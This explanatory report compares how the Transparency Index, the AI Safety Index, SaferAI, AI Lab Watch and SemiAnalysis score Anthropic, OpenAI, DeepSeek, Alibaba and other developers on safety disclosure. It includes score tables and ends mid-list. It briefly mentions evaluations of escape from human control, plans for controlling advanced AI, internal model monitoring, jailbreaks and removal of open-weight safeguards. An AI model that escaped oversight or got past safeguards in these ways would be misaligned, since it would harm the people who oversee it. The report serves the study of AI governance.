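# Safety transparency at AI companies: what the published indices measure and how Chinese and American developers compare

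## The companies, their safety documents and the indices that score them

Safety transparency is the degree to which an AI company lets outsiders see how dangerous its models might be and what it does about the danger. Most of the evidence is in documents such as test results, policies on severe risks and incident reports. Since 2023, academics, nonprofits, a research firm and one individual have scored companies on these documents. The best-known index puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of every Chinese company it covers. How much that gap means depends on what the scorers counted, which varies considerably between indices.

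### Five American companies and nine Chinese ones

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The American ones here are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Meta, xAI (Grok) and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) uses a newer name, SpaceXAI, for xAI, but the indices still list the company as xAI.

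DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known abroad. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes GLM, and Moonshot makes Kimi. Qwen, GLM and Kimi got the most Western press in the summer of 2025, according to Interconnects' *China's top 19 open model labs*. The large internet companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also train models, as do the start-ups MiniMax and StepFun.

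The words "at or near" are open to interpretation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, chose the companies on its latest list partly from the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of models. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition, citing its sustained investment (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off.

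Many of the Chinese models, including Qwen, are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Baidu used to keep its models closed but has since opened some of its flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Outsiders can test open-weight models without the company's permission. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* compared how downloadable versions of leading Chinese models and versions approved by China's internet regulator answered questions about politics, law and history. But anyone can also train away an open-weight model's safeguards, and its parameters don't show which tests the company ran before releasing it.

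### What companies publish, and the tests behind it

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued these documents with some of their major launches, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

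In a technical report, a company describes how it built a model and how well the model performs, and it may or may not include safety results. DeepSeek's technical papers, for instance, contain real detail about training data, but that detail doesn't show whether the model would help someone make a weapon. In a supplement to one paper, the company wrote that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* credits DeepSeek with clarifying where its data came from, but says it is unclear which parts the company crawled itself and which it took from existing public datasets.

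A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with severe harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. One form is the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said their most powerful models might be able to give extremists, though not states, substantial help towards a biological weapon. A company that says this has to rely on its safeguards, because it can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

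External testing is safety testing by people outside the company that built the model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families in 2025. It left the model names off most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers usually can't tell which models did badly.

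In a safety framework, a company sets out which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic's version is its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, none from a Chinese company.

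Public disclosure means information that anyone can read, rather than information that a company gives only to a regulator. For example, California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, whereas companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI give theirs to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*).

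### Who does the scoring

Scorers divide each index into indicators, which are single scored questions, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. For questions about models, they usually choose one model to represent each company in a given edition, called the flagship model. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, scored Meta on Llama 2 and Amazon on Titan Text.

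The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the oldest of the five efforts compared here. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and since October 2023 they have used 100 indicators to score each company's disclosures about how it builds a model, the model itself and its use. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Chinese ones for the first time. Klyman left the project on taking a role at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

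The AI Safety Index is much broader. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions since November 2024. In the latest, from July 2026, seven outside experts gave nine companies letter grades based on 37 indicators. The first edition graded six companies, of which only Zhipu was Chinese, according to an article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The institute takes positions on AI policy, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that is fully open about its tests could therefore lose credit because it disagrees with that policy. But this is only one of the 37 indicators, and the experts decide how much weight to give it.

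SaferAI, a France-based nonprofit according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), rates only safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had made public. It later narrowed the scope, partly because some companies publish far more papers than others. Stelling and colleagues now apply 65 weighted criteria to the text of each framework. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scores, that of the Emirati company G42.

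AI Lab Watch, the work of one person (Stein-Perlman, 2025), lists actions that companies could take to make AI safer, such as sharing information about incidents, and scores seven companies on them. The site was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it covers none of the models released in 2026. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman writes "I don’t feel great about the numbers" and describes the site as mostly a collection of information.

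SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published the newest of the five in October 2026. It checked 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety-test results for 3.6% of them. The results had to be tied to a named model, and a general statement that a model had passed safety tests did not count. The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the percentage alone cannot show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

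| Company | Transparency Index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | SaferAI (12 frameworks) | AI Lab Watch (2025) | SemiAnalysis (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Google DeepMind | yes, as Google | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| xAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| DeepSeek | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
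| Alibaba | yes | yes, as Alibaba Cloud | – | – | yes |
| Z.ai | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | – | yes |
| ByteDance | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Tencent | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Baidu | – | – | – | – | yes |
| MiniMax | – | – | – | – | yes |
| StepFun | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Companies outside this comparison | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The AI Safety Index, the best known of the five, grades only three of the nine Chinese companies. The other six, including ByteDance and Tencent, appear only in the SemiAnalysis count, which covers no American companies, so none of the five efforts allows a direct comparison between them and a company like OpenAI. Claims that Chinese developers score worse than American ones therefore rest mostly on DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

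The gaps in the table have different causes. Stein-Perlman had limited time and chose seven companies. SaferAI set out to rate every company that had kept a promise made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework. A dash in its column therefore means that the company had either not made the promise or not kept it. SaferAI found no Chinese company to include, because Zhipu and MiniMax had made the promise but published nothing, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made it.

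Two other recent efforts look at what models can do or how they behave. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform on 19 July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026). *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), published on 2 December, describes a tracker of how leading models behave as agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

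### Testing, publishing, promising, reporting and behaving

People who call a company "safe" or "transparent" may mean any of five things: it tests its model for dangers, publishes the results, promises to act on them, reports them to a regulator, or has a model that behaves safely when people use it. None of the five implies another, and there are real cases where one was true of a company and another was not.

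SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 Chinese releases, but the companies may have run tests privately. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a similar problem with its own grades. Its staff find it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

A company's promise to disclose is even weaker evidence. xAI committed in its safety framework to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it then released Grok 4 without a model card. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies must put a chatbot through a security evaluation and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release, so a company that has published nothing may still have given the government a good deal of information.

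A company can be open without behaving well, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored disclosure separately from conduct from the start. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that a company earns the point for disclosing that it does not pay its workers a living wage.

Before each launch, a hypothetical developer called Northlake tests whether its new model will help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and sends the full results to the national regulator. Testing and reporting to the regulator are two of the five measures. Northlake publishes none of the results and has no safety framework, and its released model will write working malware for any user who says it is for a class.

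Northlake would earn nothing for its evaluations on the Transparency Index, because no outsider can read them. SaferAI would have no document to rate. A count like SemiAnalysis's would list every Northlake release as lacking a safety disclosure, just as if nobody had tested it. The AI Safety Index partly covers all five activities, from testing before release to notifying governments, so its reviewers might learn of Northlake's tests if the company answered the institute's survey. They would also see the model's results on public safety benchmarks, standard sets of test questions.

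If Northlake then fixed the model so that it refused the malware requests and behaved better than any rival, but changed nothing else, the first three results would stay the same. Only the AI Safety Index grade could rise, and only through its indicators of model behavior.

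## Disclosure: what the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety. A company earns as many points for naming its web crawler, or for reporting how much water it used to train a model, as it does for publishing the results of a safety test.

### How a company wins a point

Wan and colleagues divided the 100 indicators of the 2025 edition into three sections:

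- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and human labour.
- Model (30 indicators) covers the model itself, including its design, capabilities, risks and safeguards.
- Downstream (36 indicators) covers how people use the model and what the company does about problems after release.

Seventeen of the index's 100 indicators deal most directly with safety: five on risks, five on mitigations (measures that make a model safer or protect it from theft) and seven on monitoring after release. A few others also relate to safety, such as whether a company discloses what level of risk would stop it from releasing a model.

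Every indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit. Each comes with a definition, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer. To earn the point for data size, for instance, a company has to state how much of each type of data, such as text or images, it used to train the model, to at least one significant figure.

The index's scoring rules vary in strictness. DeepSeek published which chips it used to train its R1 model and for how many hours, which is enough for an outsider to estimate the total computing power. According to Stanford CRFM, it got no point for computing power because it never gave the total itself. It did get a point for publishing a roadmap, because it had promised "multimodal support and other cutting-edge features" in an announcement.

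A company can earn the point on a safety question even if its answer is unflattering, as with the living wage question. For example, one indicator is whether the company names any outsiders who tested the model before release, and a company that says nobody did also gets the point.

The researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Seven agreed to write a report answering all 100 questions and had four weeks to do it, or six weeks if they asked for more time. The researchers then wrote reports for six other companies that they thought were too important to leave out. Of the Chinese developers contacted, Z.ai didn't reply and Baidu and 01.AI declined, which left Alibaba and DeepSeek as the only Chinese companies among the 13 with reports.

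Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent all 13 companies their draft scores, including those that had not taken part, and gave them a week to respond. Long email exchanges and calls often followed. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after this exchange, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

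### Who writes the report

AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, wrote their own reports. The researchers wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI, the French company Mistral and the image generator Midjourney. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25.

Part of this gap comes from the method. A company that fills in its own report can publish something for the first time, such as its organisation chart, whereas the researchers can only look for what is already public. This matters most for the upstream indicators, because on 59% of them, only companies that had written their own reports won the point.

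But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To check, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators for which researchers could find the evidence without the companies' help, such as open weights, terms of use and change logs. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others 3.5, a gap of 18 percentage points compared with 29 on the whole index. Six indicators are a small sample, but the results suggest that a good part of the gap reflects a real difference in transparency.

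Anthropic did not write its own report, yet it outscored Google, OpenAI and Meta, which did. Anthropic and DeepSeek did comment on their draft scores, but Alibaba did not. If Alibaba had commented and gained the average 9.7 points, it would have matched OpenAI's score, though outsiders don't know whether it had that much more to disclose.

The researchers may also have missed documents in Chinese. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the team ran an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. The agent found additional material on 16 indicators for Alibaba, 14 of them downstream, and on 17 for Mistral, so language is unlikely to be the main reason the researchers missed material. The team added the relevant finds before scoring. Wan and colleagues also concede that some indicators may assume Western arrangements, for example in how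 companies work with their governments.

### The 2025 scores

The section scores below are sums of the topic scores that Wan and colleagues published, checked against the published averages. For Writer and AI21 Labs, one point could belong in either the upstream or the downstream section.

| Company | Country | Open weights | Who wrote the report | Upstream (of 34) | Model (of 30) | Downstream (of 36) | Total |
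|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | yes | company | 34 | 28 | 33 | 95 |
| Writer | US | no | company | 23–24 | 18 | 30–31 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | yes | company | 18–19 | 21 | 26–27 | 66 |
| Anthropic | US | no | researchers | 3 | 17 | 26 | 46 |
| Google | US | no | company | 8 | 13 | 20 | 41 |
| Amazon | US | no | company | 6 | 15 | 18 | 39 |
| OpenAI | US | no | company | 1 | 13 | 21 | 35 |
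| DeepSeek | China | yes | researchers | 11 | 14 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta | US | yes | company | 7 | 12 | 12 | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | yes | researchers | 6 | 12 | 8 | 26 |
| Mistral | France | no | researchers | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Midjourney | US | no | researchers | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| xAI | US | no | researchers | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Average | | | | 9.2 | 13.8 | 17.8 | 40.7 |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the results.

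The nine American companies average 43 points, and the two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 29. IBM and Writer raise the American average a lot, but they are not frontier developers in the sense used here. The five American frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) average 33.4, about four points more than the two Chinese companies. DeepSeek scores one point higher than Meta and more than twice as high as xAI.

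The overall gap is small, but the differences in some sections are larger. In the upstream section, the two Chinese companies average 8.5 points and the five American frontier developers average 4. The Chinese companies also lead slightly in the model section, by 13 to 12. They trail only in the downstream section, where they average 7.5 and the American companies average 17.4. Alibaba and DeepSeek, like the American company xAI, scored no points for disclosing how much people use their models, who uses them or how the company monitors them after release.

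The order changes again if one counts only the 17 indicators closest to safety:

| Company | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) | Total (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these indicators, OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead of both Chinese companies, as they are in the AI Safety Index. Google is also well ahead in that index, but here it has only half of OpenAI's points. Meta and xAI score much closer to DeepSeek and Alibaba than to OpenAI. The Transparency Index therefore supports the claim that some American companies disclose more about safety than Chinese ones, but it is a poor basis for a claim about American companies in general.

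### Why the average fell

The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest result, but most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the index covered. The 2025 index added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5 points, and dropped five from 2024. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only about six points.

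Those six points are harder to explain because the indicators changed as well. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from the old list and wrote 55 new ones.

Some of the 2025 changes made points harder to earn. In 2024, a company could get a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. It also had to publish the code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible test.

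Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, rather than every source. They could also earn a point by explaining that another company, such as the cloud provider that ran the training, held the information.

Wan and colleagues don't estimate how much of the fall is due to stricter questions. Of the nine companies, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72 under the new questions. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while the other four lost fewer than ten points each. Anthropic and Mistral had also stopped writing their own reports, which probably lowered their scores.

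Some companies clearly did become more secretive. On indicators that had not changed, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had identified as Microsoft in 2024. Meta had disclosed using 16,000 Nvidia chips for its earlier model. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip but not the number, and it published no technical report.

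At the end of July 2026, the index's website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest, so the scores are old by industry standards. The researchers and companies chose the flagship models as of May 2025, so the scores are for Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires companies to publish a summary of it.

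### Three safety questions

How the scoring works in practice is easiest to see from three of the safety indicators, with DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 as examples.

The first indicator is whether the company tested the model for risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. The results have to include numbers for most of the risks the company says it considered. DeepSeek got a point under a different indicator for publishing a list of risks, including false answers, privacy, copyright and discrimination, but it got no point for testing because Stanford CRFM found no results. Only Anthropic, AI21 Labs, IBM and OpenAI got the testing point, and Google did not.

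DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in the journal Nature in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The Stanford researchers knew about the paper, since they used its supplement to award DeepSeek points for describing its training data. The results came too late to count as published with the model, so the zero seems right under the rules. But the explanation beside it is that DeepSeek provided no information about risk evaluations, which a reader could easily take to mean that it never published any.

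Another indicator is whether the company discloses whom it pays to evaluate risks. It doesn't need to give names. A single sentence could be enough, such as one saying that it hired two nonprofits and five independent contractors, or that it hired nobody. Anthropic received this point, but DeepSeek, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not.

The last of the three is whether the company shows that its safety training worked. To earn the point, it must publish results from the same risk tests before and after the training. In the sample answer, attacks meant to get help with designing biological weapons succeed 62% of the time before the training and 12% afterwards. DeepSeek said it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, to make R1 less harmful. It got a point for naming the method but missed this one because it didn't publish a before-and-after comparison. Only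 Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google each scored zero on all three questions. But Google scored 41 points overall and Alibaba 26, mostly because Google discloses more about how people may use its models and what it does after releasing them.

A point for risk testing doesn't show that a company tested for severe dangers, because the company chooses which risks to list. IBM earned all five points on risks, and its report gave results for seven kinds of harm: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. These tests may be adequate for IBM's relatively small model, but none is specifically a dangerous-capability evaluation.

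### What open weights leave hidden

Many people build on the open-weight models of Chinese developers. Qwen's downloads make it "one of the largest foundations of the open AI ecosystem", according to a report from the model-sharing site Hugging Face that Fortune (2026) quotes. One might expect companies that give their models away to do well on a transparency index.

The five companies with open-weight flagship models disclose more on average than the eight with closed ones, scoring 50 points against 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which average about 81, account for the entire lead. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, average 30, below the average for the closed companies.

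Releasing a model's weights earns only one point directly, but it makes a few others easy to earn, because anyone with the files can see how the model is built. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page for R1 lists the model's size as 671 billion parameters and includes a configuration file with enough detail to reproduce its architecture. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned three of the four points for basic information about the model, Anthropic earned one, and Google, OpenAI and xAI earned none.

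The weights don't show what text the company trained the model on. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Alibaba says it trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 119 languages and dialects. It got no point on the question of how it acquired the data. DeepSeek disclosed that it used 14.8 trillion tokens for the base model underneath R1, but it didn't disclose the share of each language or what kinds of websites the text came from. Of the open developers, only IBM got the points for those questions.

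Computing power and cost also can't be determined from a model's weights, so outsiders know them only if the company discloses them. DeepSeek scored four of the nine points for computing power, behind only IBM and Writer. It reported training its base model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, and Stanford CRFM estimates that the whole process took about 67 days. DeepSeek also put the cost of the chips at about $5.6 million for the base model and $294,000 for R1, but it got no point for cost because those figures covered only computing. Alibaba scored one of the nine points for computing power, for disclosing whose computers it used.

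Having a model's weights doesn't let anyone train it from scratch, because that takes code and data. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code for training its flagship. The OSAI Index, a separate index of open models, describes Alibaba's release for another of its models, QwQ-32B, as sparse source code and some examples for fine-tuning, which is additional training of a finished model.

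Outsiders can run their own safety tests on an open-weight model, but those tests can't show what the company knew when it released the model, or whether bad results would have made the company hold it back.

Use is the hardest thing to track, because people who have downloaded a model can run it on their own computers without telling the developer. Hugging Face can count downloads, but a download might be a student trying the model once or a company serving it to a million customers.

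### Does the scoring suit open developers?

One objection is that this kind of scoring treats open developers unfairly. Releasing a whole model earns a company one point, the same as a closed developer can earn by publishing a change log. Several indicators also make more sense for a company that controls access to its model. For example, one covers how a company protects its weights from theft, which is unnecessary when the weights are free to download.

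The researchers heard a version of this criticism after the first edition in 2023. A commenter on AI Snake Oil called it a fundamental flaw that the open models Llama and BLOOM had scored so close to GPT-4, which the commenter considered not transparent at all. The researchers replied that open developers were much more transparent about how they built their models, but that they also wanted to measure the effects of models in use.

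That answer is fair only if open developers can realistically earn the points on use, and IBM and AI21 Labs show that they can. IBM earned four of the five points for usage data, six of the seven for the model's impact and all seven for monitoring after release. AI21 Labs earned only one point for usage data, but five of the seven in each of the other two groups.

An open developer can earn a point for explaining why it can't provide certain information. IBM, for instance, told the researchers that it lacked information from the businesses running its models. Open developers can also earn the point on theft, because a company only has to describe its protections or say that it has none. IBM and AI21 Labs earned that point, but DeepSeek did not because it disclosed nothing on the subject.

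Alibaba and DeepSeek also have less excuse for not disclosing this information than a developer that only releases weights. Wan and colleagues class both as companies that run a consumer app and sell direct access to their models. They can't see how their models are used on other people's computers, but they could publish figures for their own services.

Mistral, which has released well-known open models, scored 18 points in 2025, 37 fewer than in 2024. The researchers assessed an open model, Mistral 7B, in 2024 and a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025, so the low score isn't evidence that the index penalises open developers. If anything, Mistral lost points by closing its flagship, including all 15 it had earned upstream.

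The objection is stronger when applied to the index's weighting. Someone studying a model's safety would probably rather have its weights than a change log, a roadmap and an organisation chart, yet those three documents together earn three times as many points. A different weighting would raise DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores, but their safety results would still be missing.

IBM and AI21 Labs are also unusual in selling mainly to businesses, which may want to know about training data and risks before they build on a model. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30. Writer, which sells to businesses, scored 72 with a closed model. Customer demand for documentation may therefore affect scores more than open weights do, and DeepSeek and Alibaba may have had little commercial reason to write it.

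## Safety practice: how the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, experts judge each company's safety practice and assign letter grades instead of counting points. In the Summer 2026 edition, no company got higher than a C+, and the three Chinese companies got D-, D- and F.

### From evidence to a letter

The institute's staff collected system cards, research papers, policy documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. On 20 April they emailed the companies a 35-question survey about things that companies rarely make public, such as how they use new models internally before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not, though xAI had answered before.

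The staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets, one for each of six domains, with 37 indicators in all. Each indicator is a heading under which the staff described what they found about every company, and it carries no points, unlike the indicators in the Transparency Index. Under watermarking, for example, they noted that Google puts a hidden pattern in text its models write, that OpenAI has developed a similar method but not adopted it, and that they found nothing from Anthropic.

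Seven outside experts volunteered to do the grading, according to the Future of Life Institute. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Four others work at universities in North America and Britain, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

Each expert graded only the domains they knew about, giving every company one letter per domain on a short scale set by the institute. In Risk Assessment, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing with independent review, a C means partial testing with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. The standards are absolute, so a company doesn't get a better grade just because its rivals are worse.

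The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer could decide, for example, whether a company's incident record matters more than its benchmark results. The institute says it left the weights open so that experts could emphasise what they considered most critical.

The institute then converts the letters to numbers on the American grade point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus sign adds 0.3 and a minus sign subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to score each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

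Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four in Governance and Accountability would count two and a half times as much toward the total as each of the ten in Information Sharing.

### Which practices earn credit

The six domains reward quite different things:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests of the company's current flagship model. Companies get credit for testing for dangerous capabilities, trying hard to bring those capabilities out, running human uplift trials, letting outsiders test the model or check the company's own tests, and paying people who find flaws.
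- Current Harms (9 indicators) covers four sets of safety benchmarks, protection against users training away a model's safeguards, watermarking, privacy, the company's response to serious incidents, and its military work.
- Safety Frameworks (4 indicators) covers how well a company's published framework identifies severe risks, sets limits, plans for models that reach those limits and puts someone in charge. The headings come from SaferAI, but the institute's reviewers do the grading.
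- Existential Safety (4 indicators) covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models inside the company, published safety research and support for outside researchers.
- Governance and Accountability (4 indicators) covers whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety before profit. The other three indicators are about whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10 indicators) covers how openly a company explains its models' instructions and intended behaviour, which voluntary schemes it has joined, how it reports incidents, and what it says about extreme risks and regulation.

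For the indicator on safety research, the institute listed papers relevant to extreme risks from 2023 to May 2026, building on a list Stein-Perlman had compiled for AI Lab Watch. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

Other evidence needs more interpretation. Anthropic got the only B in Governance and Accountability. A reviewer might give it credit partly because a trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company, can eventually choose most of its board. The institute describes this structure as experimental, and the trust gains its powers in stages.

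Releasing a model's weights can both help and hurt a company's grade. DeepSeek and Z.ai release the weights of their flagship models, which counts against them in the Current Harms domain because anyone can train away the safeguards. Open weights count in their favor under the privacy indicator in the same domain, because people can run the model on their own computers. The staff also noted, under support for outside researchers, that open weights give those researchers deep access. Reviewers decide how to balance these points, so it's hard to say whether releasing weights raises or lowers a company's grade overall.

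In Information Sharing, Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts) and a detailed account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI publishes only an account of intended behavior, which is about 28,000 words long. xAI has released some system prompts, and the other six companies publish neither.

### The grades

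| Company | Country | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
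| Z.ai | China | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one letter grade. The gap among the American companies is larger, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind averaging 2.32 and Meta and xAI averaging 0.99.

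Meta and xAI together scored only about a quarter of a point higher than the Chinese companies, and Meta accounts for all of that lead. xAI scored lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba. Meta and xAI were also close to the Chinese companies on the Transparency Index's safety questions, so this finding doesn't depend on one panel of reviewers.

The top three have a much more secure lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a higher letter grade than every Chinese company in every domain, so no weighting of the six domains could have put a Chinese company ahead of any of them.

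Meta's lead depends more on how the domains are weighted, because Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta in Current Harms. But Z.ai would overtake Meta only if that domain counted for roughly 40% of the total instead of 17%.

The Future of Life Institute seems to round scores down when it turns them back into letters. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the company got a C+. By the same rule, OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, as the report's table shows. The text above the table gives OpenAI a C+, probably by mistake. The institute's web page for the edition describes a different scale, which has whole letters with no pluses or minuses.

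The best grade in Existential Safety was a D+. In another slip, the institute writes that no company exceeded a C-, which is true but imprecise.

Rounding down also explains why Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba's, even though its printed letters average lower. The two companies have the same letters in five domains, but in the sixth, Governance, Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. Averaging the printed letters gives Alibaba 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57.

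Both results can be right, because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, about twice the range of any other grade in the table. Z.ai's three Fs may have been near the top of that range. All nine companies have published scores higher than the average of their printed letters, by between 0.06 and 0.31 points. The scores are therefore better than the letters for comparing companies.

### The benchmarks in Current Harms

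Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in Current Harms, against a D- for Meta and an F for xAI. Someone might take this to mean that the Chinese companies' models behave more safely. Four of the domain's nine indicators do measure how models behave, using standard tests:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests, including one of resistance to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and one of social discrimination.
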